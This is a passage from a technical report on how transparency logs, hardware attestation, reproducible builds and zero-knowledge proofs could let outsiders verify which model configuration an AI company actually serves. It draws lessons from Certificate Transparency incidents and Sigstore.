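A log makes it harder for a company to deny later that it deployed a bad configuration, but doesn't stop the company from deploying one. It may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but will have little effect on an anonymous reseller.

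### From website certificates to AI services

Certificate Transparency grew out of the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate authority. A certificate authority issues certificates, which are signed files in which it vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website, such as a bank's. Browsers rely on these certificates when they connect to the site. Anyone holding a wrongly issued certificate can impersonate the site, and at the time the site's owner had no good way to find out that one existed. Certificate Transparency logs record each certificate, so owners can search for ones they never requested. The logs don't record whether the authority properly checked the applicant's identity.

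*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) reported that the system had grown to more than 10 billion certificates and that browser makers had removed authorities that broke the rules. Browser makers could impose this penalty because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. There is no comparable group between AI companies and their users.

Sigstore applied the same idea to software after the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how a developer uses it:

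1. The developer creates a temporary pair of keys and logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login. It typically expires after about 10 minutes.
3. The developer signs the hash of the software and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor.
4. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the developer publishes with the software. Nobody needs the private key again.

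With temporary keys, publishers don't have to manage signing keys themselves. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already let publishers sign uploads with keys they managed, but publishers used the option for fewer than 2% of its models.

Rekor's entries show who signed which file and when, but not whether the file is safe. Someone who takes over a developer's login can also sign files in that developer's name. Those signatures still appear in the public log, so developers who monitor it can spot them.

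Meiklejohn and colleagues extended Sigstore to AI models, whose files are much larger than most software. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about one second, and hashing the 405-billion-parameter version, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Signing and logging added about half a second to each. People who download a signed model can check that they have the same version as everyone else. The signature does not show how the publisher trained the model or what it does, as Meiklejohn and colleagues note. Users of a hosted model cannot make this check because they have no files.

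The Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft proposed, comes closer to a hosted model. Their main example is an AI service with which people discuss their health. It runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can tell a distant user the hash of the code it has loaded, but a hash alone gives the user no reason to trust the code. The proposal adds a public history:

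1. The service provider reviews an update and signs a claim that endorses the hash of the new program.
2. The Code Transparency Service checks the claim against its registration policy, adds it to a public log and returns a *receipt*, which contains an inclusion proof and a signed root.
3. The cloud company loads the program into a trusted execution environment.
4. Before sending anything private, the user's software checks that the hardware's report, the claim and the receipt all refer to the same program.

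A transparency log protects against an attack that tests of a service's answers can't detect. A provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, might send one person's requests to a special version that gives the same answers but copies every message to a third party. That person's software would refuse to connect unless the provider had registered the special version in the public log, where an auditor could find it. The auditor might find it months later, after the messages had leaked, so the defence relies on the provider's fear of exposure.

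The registration policy can block some changes in advance, for example by requiring an authorised manager's signature or a program built by an approved service. It can't detect a well-hidden backdoor, and Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a few organisations to have the resources for a full audit.

Microsoft has since built a related service called Signing Transparency, which Microsoft says records each time someone signs a piece of software. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025) found one medium-risk problem, which was gone by the end of the review, and noted that some of the service's assurances depend on hardware, system secrets and users. Microsoft lists four products that the service covers. All four are security infrastructure, such as key storage, and none serves an AI model, so Apple's log for its AI servers is a closer precedent.

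### A record for a deployed configuration

A log for an AI service would have to cover more than files and programs, because a system prompt or routing rule can change the answers as much as new weights can. Valsorda calls the design of the entry the most important part of deploying a log. It needs enough detail for monitors to find the entries that concern them, without exposing private information. A record for an imaginary service might look like this:

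| Field | Example | Visible to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Service | example-model-2, API, all regions | Yes |
| Earlier record it replaces | Record 5 | Yes |
| Weights | Hash of the signed list of model files | Yes |
| Precision | 8-bit | Yes |
| System prompt | Hash of the template and of the code that fills it in | Hash only |
| Filters | A separate hash for each classifier and its threshold | Hash only |
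| Routing rule | Flagged biology requests go to example-model-1 | Yes, except thresholds |
| Tools and sampling | Web search on, default temperature 1.0 | Yes |
| Serving software | Hash of the complete software image | Yes |
| Evaluation report | Hash of the report, and the record number of the configuration tested | Yes |
| Start time | 3 March, 14:00 UTC | Yes |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 90 days | Yes |
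| Approvers | Signatures of a release manager and a safety reviewer | Yes |

The case reports suggest some of what to record. Grok's July 2025 failure came from a code change that a hash of the intended prompt file would not have revealed, so the record also covers the code that assembles the prompt. It includes the product and region because one model name can refer to different services.

The evaluation field would reveal the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between the tested model and the served one. If the report in record 6 covers the configuration in record 4, readers can see that the company changed something after testing and ask whether the change was large enough to matter.

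Two signatures in a log entry don't stop one person from changing the service unless the company's servers reject any configuration without both signatures. Outsiders would also need evidence that the servers do this.

### Keeping some fields secret

A company may have good reasons to hide its system prompt or the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. It can instead log a *commitment*, which is a hash computed from the text and a long random number together, and show the text and the number to an auditor later.

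Each field needs its own commitment, so that the company can show an auditor a filter without showing the prompt. The company should reuse a field's commitment until the text changes. If it used a new random number in every record, the hash would change each time, and outsiders couldn't tell an edited prompt from an unchanged one.

A commitment is useless if the company loses the original. Valsorda points out that losing it looks exactly like refusing to reveal it, so the keyserver saves each key before logging the key's hash. A stricter rule for an AI company would require it to give an outside custodian a copy of each secret prompt and filter before logging it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest a similar registration policy that checks whether reputable storage holds the materials an auditor will need.

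Hashes also help because nobody can delete a log entry. If a system prompt contained someone's personal details, publishing its text in the log would expose them permanently.

A company that runs private versions of a model for individual customers might want to hide the customers' names, but each customer has to be able to find its own records. Hashing the names wouldn't hide them, because a rival could hash a list of likely customers and look for matches. Valsorda faced the same problem with email addresses and used a *verifiable random function*, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. Outsiders then have to ask the operator about one name at a time, and the operator can limit how often they ask. If a customer leaves and wants its history hidden, the operator stops answering queries about that name.

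Commitments don't hide when a change happens. If a filter's hash changes at three in the morning, attackers will guess that the company has just fixed a weakness and may look for other platforms still running the old filter.

### Logging daily changes

A company that runs 20 services and edits each one's system prompt every day would add 7,300 entries to the log a year, and would take 137 years to reach a million. The prototype of the Code Transparency Service could register 1,550 claims a second, so it could register a year of the company's entries in about five seconds.

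Logging need not hold up urgent repairs. In the keyserver, collecting the witnesses' signatures adds less than a second. A company has to hash a very large model only once for each set of files, so an emergency prompt change can reuse the existing hash. Certificate logs can also return a signed promise to add an entry within a fixed time, which allows the entry itself to be added later.

Reading the entries is the harder problem. Most of the 7,300 would be small changes in wording, and a change that weakened a safety filter would be easy to overlook among them. Short entries would help. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing logs, describes software updates that record only what differs from an earlier complete entry. An AI company could log a full record for each new set of weights and a short one for each prompt edit, plus a full record every month so that readers don't have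 to reconstruct the current state from a long series of changes. It should also label each entry by what changed. A company could mislabel a filter change as a wording change, but the wrong label would stay in the log for an auditor to find.

System prompts often include the date or facts about the user, so the final text may differ on every request. Logging each version would be impractical and would threaten privacy. The company can instead log the template and the code that fills it in, and add an entry only when either changes.

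Serving software is harder to log because a large company runs many versions at once. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded an average of between three and four new configuration labels a day for gpt-4.1. Logging every switch between configurations would produce many entries of little use. The company could instead log each configuration once when it enters service and once when it leaves. A customer would then know that an answer should have come from one of the configurations in use that day, but not which one. If two of them behaved very differently, the customer would need each answer to come with its record number.

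### Giving notice of a shutdown

A log can hold commitments as well as records of past events. Before issuing a certificate, an authority can log a *precertificate*, which Laurie and colleagues treat as a binding statement of intent. An authority that logs an improper precertificate is as accountable as if it had issued the certificate.

An AI company could log its plan to retire a model in the same way. The notice would name the service, its last day, any replacement and the people who approved the decision. The service's existing record would set the waiting period, 90 days in the example above, and witnesses' signatures would show when the notice became public, so the company couldn't backdate it. Under such a rule, anyone could have shown that DeepSeek's four days' notice for V4 Pro was too short. If the company shortens the waiting period, the change should take effect only after the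 old period has run out. Otherwise, the company could cut the period to zero and retire the model the same afternoon.

A customer also needs to distinguish a log that has nothing new to record from one that is no longer maintained. Nobody outside xAI could do this with its repository of Grok prompts. Certificate logs solve this with a *heartbeat*: if a log receives nothing new for a set period, it has to sign the same root again with a new timestamp. The keyserver does this once a day.

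A heartbeat of that kind shows that the log is running, but says nothing about the AI service. The company would have to add its own daily statement that the configurations in the log are the only ones in use. Monitors could then interpret several kinds of silence:

| What monitors see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The service stops after a logged notice has run its course | A planned retirement |
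| The service stops with no notice in the log | An outage or an unannounced shutdown |
| The service still answers, but the daily statements have stopped | The records may be out of date |
| The statements continue, but tests of the answers show a clear change | A fault, or a change the company did not log |

One missed day probably means a broken script, so the rules should specify how many missed days count as a warning. The company could also sign a false statement every morning, but it would then have lied under its own signature on a particular date, which is more serious than leaving a web page out of date.

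A waiting period can't bind a government. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on the day it received the US order. A log would need a separate entry type for emergency withdrawals, which would name the authority behind the decision and could be published a few hours after the withdrawal. If an order also forbade the company to explain itself, the company might stop publishing its daily statements, although a government could try to forbid that too.

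The log itself may eventually close. Laurie and colleagues recommend that a certificate log announce the closure, stop accepting entries and publish a final checkpoint. The operator can then destroy the signing key, and clients who know the final checkpoint can detect any later addition. The old entries stay online for as long as people need them.

*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a public procedure of this kind for a certificate log. The notice of 12 January set a two-hour window on "Monday 2026-01-16", but that date was a Friday. Valsorda confirmed on Monday 19 January that the log was offline. To avoid such contradictions, a shutdown notice that software can read should give the time once, in a single format. The log's archive remains available as a torrent, which lets many people hold and share copies, so access to its entries no longer depends on the former operator.

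## How transparency logs have failed in operation

Certificate Transparency has the longest operating record of any transparency log system, with certificates going back to 2013. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* covers 127.4 billion log entries from 84 active logs and 115 that no longer accept new entries. Hardware faults, software bugs and human mistakes have damaged these logs, and the incident reports are the best available guide to what could go wrong with a log for an AI service.

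Browsers depend on the logs indirectly. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it sends a copy to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which is the operator's promise to publish the certificate. The website presents these receipts with its certificate. The browser checks the signatures on the receipts but doesn't look in the logs.

### A flipped bit and an exposed key

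On 30 June 2021 a monitor called Cert Spotter calculated a root hash from the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The result didn't match the root that DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor, traced the mismatch to a single entry. He flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn and found one of the altered hashes in the tree, as he explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed one bit before DigiCert signed the root.

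From that entry on, nobody could check the log's contents against its signed roots. DigiCert could not repair the log because it was infeasible to find a certificate that produced the wrong hash. Signing a corrected root would have left two signed roots for the same size, the sign of cheating that monitors look for. Google's Chrome team retired the log three weeks later. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was to blame.

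Operators can repair a log if the signed roots are correct and only the published entries are wrong. Ayer told the mailing list that handles such incidents that this was the case with an earlier log, Nimbus 2018. An independent copy also helps. According to the incident report *Oak 2022*, staff at the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data for all of them from Google's copy.

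In May 2020, attackers broke into the machines running DigiCert's CT2 log through newly disclosed flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert found out the next day. The attackers could have requested the key that signed the log's receipts. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, doubted that they had, because they had made no effort to hide and were using the machines to run other services. But DigiCert couldn't rule it out, so it assumed they had the key.

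Anyone with the key could sign receipts for certificates that CT2 had never published. Chrome retired the log but continued to count receipts dated up to the start of 4 May, roughly a day after the break-in. A forged CT2 receipt was not enough by itself, because each certificate also needed a receipt from another log in good standing, as O'Brien explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020). Rejecting all of CT2's receipts would have made Chrome refuse millions of certificates. O'Brien added that Chrome responds to nearly every log incident as if it were deliberate, because it can't distinguish accidents from misconduct.

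Neither incident affected people browsing the web, nor did the seven earlier log failures that Ayer counted. Browser makers had expected some logs to fail. In 2021, Chrome and Apple required two to five receipts, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and at least one had to come from a log that was still approved. Mozilla requires two receipts from different log operators, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

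An AI company with a single log would have no backup if that log failed. If its customers' software required a valid proof, one flipped bit in the log could cut them off from the service. If the software kept working without one, an attacker could damage the log to disable the check. The company should send each record to at least two separately managed logs, and customers should know in advance what their software will do if a log fails.

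### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Millions of devices use the service at that address to look up websites. An attacker with one of the certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Android, Apple's systems, Chrome and Firefox did not.

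Fina had put the certificates in public logs, but nobody drew attention to them for more than eighteen months, until a post appeared on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported the problem to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudged both reports. The company began to investigate only after a message appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong IP address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused them.

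The logs worked correctly in this case. Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service for its customers, so few companies were better placed to notice. But its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also filtered alerts poorly, and there were so many that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains.

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble with alerts. Its monitoring service covers more than 650,000 customer domains, and a single certificate can renew up to six times a year. If each domain had one such certificate, renewals alone could produce almost four million emails a year. One customer who turned the alerts off wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) describes a filter that Cloudflare introduced in August 2026. Cloudflare now records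 a hash of each new public key before it requests a certificate. When a certificate appears in a log, the monitor checks its key against these hashes and sends an alert only if Cloudflare did not create the key.

The case was also a partial success for public logging. Cloudflare used the public record to list nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. It soon found the rest and confirmed that no other unauthorised certificates existed for its names. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve and revoked the last three the next morning. Ayer credits public logs with exposing several untrustworthy authorities that browsers then stopped trusting.

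An AI service would first have to find someone with a reason to read its log. A bank will want to know about a false certificate for its own name, but a change to a shared model affects thousands of customers slightly, and each can hope that someone else is watching. Logs for signed software already have this problem. Publishers have to check Sigstore's log, Rekor, for signatures they didn't make, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports that developers were still getting a tool for these checks ready for production use in December 2025.

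A flood of trivial entries would be harder for AI customers to filter than certificate renewals were for Cloudflare. Cloudflare can discard routine alerts because it has a list of the keys it created. An AI company's security team could likewise catch an intruder or a rogue employee by comparing the log with a list of approved changes. Customers have no such list, so they would have to rely on the company's labels.

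Many entries in an AI company's log would also be unreadable. A certificate lists its issuer and the names it covers, and Fina's certificates were full of obvious test data, including a fictional organisation called "TEST D.D.". If an AI company logs only the hash of its system prompt, a reader can see that the prompt has changed but not whether the new one is harmless or tells the model to ignore criticism of the company's founder. Auditors would need the right to see the text and a schedule for inspecting it. Otherwise the hash is useful only after something has gone wrong and a court or regulator demands the original.

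### Certificates that never reached a log

Cloudflare calls its discovery lucky because Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. Browsers require logging receipts, but most of the programs that connect to services such as 1.1.1.1 do not. DigiCert let customers opt out of logging until 1 June 2026, when it began to log every publicly trusted website certificate, according to its *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*.

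A program that requires receipts may still get no protection from them. Chrome's documentation on Certificate Transparency warns about apps that use a frozen list of trusted logs. The list includes two imitation logs whose signing keys are freely available, so anyone can produce the receipts an unlogged certificate needs to pass the app's check. Google planned to break such apps temporarily from July 2026, as a warning to developers it could not contact.

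A new design called Merkle Tree Certificates makes logging harder to skip. At present, an authority can sign a certificate that never reaches a log. In the new design, according to Transparency.dev, the authority first adds an entry to its own log and then signs a checkpoint that covers the entry. A proof that the entry is in the log replaces the authority's signature on the individual certificate, so a browser that accepts only this kind of certificate cannot accept one until the authority has logged it.

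An AI company could leave out a configuration as easily as Fina could have left out a certificate. It might log its main service but omit an experiment on 1% of users or a special version for one government. The log would look complete, so outsiders would discover the omission only if someone noticed odd answers or heard from an insider. To copy the new certificate design, the company would have to set up its servers to load only configurations already in the log, and then prove to outsiders that the servers worked that way.

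### Overloaded, inaccessible and closed logs

Many certificate logs accept submissions from anyone, so outsiders can overload them. In August 2026, one party that copies certificates between logs started sending them to Tuscolo2026h2, and submissions rose from about 20 a second to 100 to 400 a second. A day later, the log rejected most submissions for half an hour, and some senders waited up to 80 seconds for a reply. An automated check alerted the operators when new checkpoints fell behind schedule. Valsorda (2026) writes in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that his phone had run out of battery, so a colleague had to deal with the problem alone.

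The colleague blocked the sender's addresses and the log recovered immediately. It lost no accepted certificates and stayed readable throughout. The operators then made the log check whether it had room for a submission before doing more demanding work on it. When the same sender came back the next day from new addresses, the log ran faster than it had before the flood.

Rate limits can also keep monitors from reading a log. In 2022 another Yeti log limited downloads so tightly that monitors could hardly copy the whole log in a reasonable time. In *Yeti 2022-2 Rate Limits* (2022), Ayer complained that it was rejecting requests even when they came less than once every two minutes. Two months later Chrome announced that it would retire the log for a different reason, an unrecoverable database failure (DeBlasio, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, 2022).

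If only an AI company could add to its log, outsiders could not flood it, but the company would still control how fast people could read it. The company could hide an embarrassing entry by strictly limiting downloads, without altering the log. Independent copies would remedy this if their owners made them early and kept them up to date.

Receipts from several logs would also help if one log closed. DigiCert shut down its oldest log, CT1, on 4 January 2022. It had announced the closure in December on a mailing list meant for technical discussion, and Chrome posted its own notice six days after the shutdown. O'Brien (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, said that Chrome would watch that list in future and clarify how operators should announce closures. Websites could rely on receipts from other logs in the meantime. If an AI company went bankrupt and its only log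 went offline, customers would lose both the model and the record of what it had been.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A split view could hide a change aimed at a single customer. Suppose an AI company wants to give one law firm a version of its model that copies every conversation to a third party. The firm's software requires an inclusion proof, so the company builds two trees of eight records. In the first tree, record 6 describes the version that copies conversations, and in the second it describes the ordinary version. The company signs both roots, then gives the first to the firm and the second to everyone else.

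The firm's inclusion proof is valid because record 6 is in the firm's tree, but the proof can't show whether anyone else has the same root. Consistency proofs don't help at first, because the company can add record 9 to both trees and prove to each audience that the tree they see has only grown. But the company has to keep the two audiences from comparing checkpoints for as long as the log lasts.

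*Gossip* methods let clients compare checkpoints with one another. Engineers drafted a gossip protocol for Certificate Transparency, but browsers never adopted it. Gossip usually exposes a split view only after the client has accepted the false history, and by then the law firm's conversations would have leaked. It also fails if the attacker can block the firm's messages to all the clients that were shown the other history.

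Witnesses check that versions of the log are consistent before the client accepts anything. A witness that has signed one version will not sign a conflicting one, because no consistency proof can connect the two. Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs, describes witness countersigning as a gossip protocol built into the log. The countersignatures travel with the proof, so a client can check them without contacting anyone else, but it has to know which witnesses to trust.

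A witness doesn't keep the entries, so an operator could collect countersignatures and then refuse to let anyone read the log. A *mirror* prevents this by storing and publishing a full copy as well as countersigning. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (Benjamin, 2025) points out that if an authority split its log, each mirror would be locked to one version and would publish it. Someone who read all the mirrors would find both histories.

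Mirrors matter particularly for Merkle Tree Certificates because each certificate authority will log its own certificates, just as an AI company might log its own configurations. Chrome therefore plans to require a countersignature from another organisation's mirror. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, writes that there are "few incentives to operate a CT log" and that logging capacity has been a problem for years. So Chrome expects the authorities, at least initially, to run mirrors that all the others can use.

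Most of this was still in testing in 2026. Chrome's test programme requires two countersignatures, one from the authority and one from a mirror, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026). *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's policy requires three. Google's timetable puts the new certificates into production by the end of 2027, according to the summary in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026).

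General-purpose witnesses are no further along. Google's staging witness has automated monitoring, but a failure doesn't page an engineer. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" because it runs the developers' newest code. The second version of Rekor has built-in witnessing, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, but Sigstore has decided to keep the first version as its default for the foreseeable future. An AI company that wanted witnesses for its log today would have to rely largely on test systems or recruit its own.

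None of the incidents above was a split view. This is only weak evidence that split views are rare, because one aimed at a few people could easily have gone unnoticed when their browsers never compared checkpoints with anyone.

### Where the comparison with certificates breaks down

AI services have no equivalent of the browser makers, who can enforce logging by rejecting unlogged certificates. Most programs that use an AI model check only that they have reached the right company's server. They accept answers from any model configuration, logged or not, and few people would notice if the log disappeared. A few services built on hardware attestation are exceptions.

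It is also unclear who would write the software that refuses an unlogged model. Google can use Chrome to enforce logging rules on DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, because DigiCert doesn't control Chrome. But many people use AI through an app from the company that runs the model, and that company can remove an inconvenient check in an update. Business customers are in a better position because they write their own programs or buy them from other vendors. A large cloud platform could also require logging for every model it sells.

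Certificates are also easier to check than deployed models, because a browser receives the whole certificate and can verify that the receipts belong to it. A model's answer doesn't show which configuration produced it.

Penalties are also harder to enforce with AI models. A website can replace a certificate with an equivalent one from another authority, but even that has proved difficult at scale. Ayer notes that authorities have often missed deadlines for withdrawing faulty certificates or declined to withdraw them. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model has no equivalent to switch to, so it is likely to forgive a missing log entry.

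AI records would also have to last longer than certificate records. The draft standard for the new certificates, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), lets operators delete entries long after the certificates expire, and Chrome's test rules require them to keep entries for only 14 days after expiry. This makes sense for certificates, since browsers reject expired ones. But a researcher or a court may need to know in 2030 which configuration produced a result in 2026.

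Chrome's plan for mirrors may be the easiest part to copy. If AI companies had to mirror and countersign one another's logs, at least one rival would have a commercial reason to notice missing or late entries in each log. But rivals might agree to overlook each other's lapses, so customers or a regulator would need their own mirror.

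## Proving which model produced an answer

A public log can show which configuration an AI company claims to run, but a customer also needs evidence that a particular answer came from that configuration. Hardware can supply this evidence by signing a report of the software it has loaded. Alternatively, the company can attach a mathematical proof to the answer, or someone with a copy of the model can repeat part of the computation. These methods need more help from the company than the statistical tests described earlier, but they support firmer conclusions.

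### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, the hardware-isolated area of a processor mentioned earlier. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chip that runs the model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the general method, and *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype. A service that wanted to prove which model it runs would work as follows:

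1. The chip maker puts a unique secret key into each chip. That key vouches for the key that signs the chip's reports, and a chain of certificates leads back to the maker.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the operating system and the serving program. After each piece, it replaces its running record with a hash of the old record and the new piece's hash. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so it can't hide what loaded before it.
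3. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record, or stops if the hash is not the expected one. The hardware has already measured this program, so a client can tell that it performs the check.
4. The protected machine creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
5. The hardware signs a report that contains the record, a hash of the new public key and a one-time random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
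6. The client checks the signature, compares the record with an entry in a public log, and confirms that the public key is the one in the report. If any check fails, it refuses to connect. Otherwise it encrypts the prompt so that only this machine can read it.

The key pair prevents an operator from showing the client a genuine report from a compliant machine and then running the prompt on a different one. The other machine lacks the private key, so it can't decrypt the prompt.

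The OpenPcc team ran a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 graphics chip. Getting a fresh report took about two seconds, but the client could reuse it for five minutes, and the client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. The median delay before the first token was 6.7% longer than in the same service without protection, and the median loss of speed after that was 3.8%. In a similar test, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with a single user but less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to a busy provider's load. These figures may not hold for the largest models, which need many graphics chips working together.

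### What the measurement has to cover

A report covers only what the machine hashed. If a setting outside the record can switch off a filter, an operator can change the service without changing the report. Gloria Z thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because exploiting them requires no attack on the hardware or the hash function. For an AI service, the record would have to include the system prompt, default sampling settings and filter thresholds as well as the programs.

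A hash of the weights can be correct even when the customer gets a different model. If the serving program hashes a 16-bit file and then converts it to 4 bits as it loads, the hash is correct but the customer gets a quantized copy. A scheme that hashes the weights without fixing their order has a similar flaw, since the same numbers in different positions make a different model.

OpenPcc is designed to keep prompts private, and the client checks it lists include a hash of the firmware but not of the weights. A machine with out-of-date security software can also pass these checks. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat such machines as insecure as soon as the maker has patched a known flaw. This stricter rule is safer, but it would cut customers off from the service until the operator installed the update.

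The record also describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it runs later. Someone who took over the operating system could alter a program or configuration file after the hardware had measured it. OpenPcc makes this harder by removing remote login, the command line and the tools for installing software.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that the machine loaded certain files, but those files may contain an unreliable or dangerous model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the model's safety evaluation inside a trusted execution environment too, and checking that the code and weights match those in deployment. This would provide a chain of custody, which Abraham and Bucknall found at none of the nine companies they examined.

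The report also covers only the machine the client has connected to. An operator could run ten attested machines for customers whose software checks reports, and a thousand ordinary ones for everyone else. It could even run a different model in a second virtual machine on the same hardware, and the first could not detect it because the hardware isolates the two.

A measured program can also forward a prompt to a model on another machine. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal assistant that runs in a trusted execution environment but sends its prompts to Anthropic's ordinary API. The report on the assistant is accurate but doesn't identify the model that answers. To cover routing, an operator would have to run the router inside a measured machine and have it check the report of every machine it forwards requests to. Prompts may also go through a reseller. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private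 Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes gateways that forward encrypted prompts without being able to read them. The customer's own software still has to check the report, because a customer who leaves the check to the reseller has to trust the reseller.

Attestation doesn't stop the operator from publishing a new version. If the customer's software accepts any configuration in the public log, it will accept the new one as soon as the operator logs it. If it accepts only one fixed hash, it will refuse the new version, so the customer finds out immediately but has no service until somebody approves the change. If the operator withdraws the old version, attestation doesn't let anyone keep it running.

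The customer has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who can certify a key in the maker's name can produce a valid report for any software without owning a chip. Open chip designs would let outsiders check more of the hardware, though factories and supply chains would still be hard to inspect.

### Reproducible builds

The client in step 6 knows that a program's hash matches the log, but a hash doesn't show what the program does. People can read its source code, which a compiler turns into the file the machine runs. Normally two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because their compilers or libraries differ or the process inserts details such as the time. The files' hashes then differ too, so neither person can show that the running program came from the published code.

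A *reproducible build* fixes every input, including the compiler and each library, so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the source, build the program, hash the result and compare that hash with the ones in the log and the hardware's report. If all three match, the machine loaded the code that the auditor read.

When a full reproducible build is impractical, a developer can have an outside service such as GitHub Actions compile the code and sign a statement about the source it used. This is easier, but auditors then have to trust that service. According to OpenPcc's survey, outsiders can't rebuild the software running in the private AI designs from Apple, Google or Anthropic to confirm its hash.

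Weights are harder to treat this way because they come from training and nobody can read them like source code. But developers can make quantization repeatable. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tested this in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. One compiler setting made the files identical on every platform tested, with negligible loss of quality, but it was not the default as of September 2026.

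Without that setting, honestly produced files differ slightly, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest publisher could use that tolerance to alter roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights in a common 4-bit format. Checking only part of the file doesn't help much against such sparse tampering. If a publisher has altered one of a file's 1,000 blocks, an auditor has to recompute 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

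### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on the machine that ran it. *Inference* is the process of running a trained model to get an answer, and a *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about it is true without revealing anything else, such as the weights. *zkComposer* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement:

1. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the weights.
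2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and commits to the intermediate results.
3. It computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to that prompt, give that answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, without the weights and without running the model.

Checking can take far less work than computing. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

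*A*(*B r*) = *C r*

This takes about 50 million. These systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. If the prime is about two billion, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Practical proof systems apply related random checks to the whole model. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider can't choose its intermediate results to suit those numbers.

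For a long time, this approach was too slow for useful models. *ZKTorch* (2025) needed 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. The specialised design in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds for the same model. For larger models, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports proving times of under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model with the system zkLLM, and 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model with zkPyTorch. In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that such proofs still slowed inference by several orders of magnitude.

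Systems published between August and November 2026 are much faster:

| System | Date | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| Attestable's prover | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 134.8 MiB |
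| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB |

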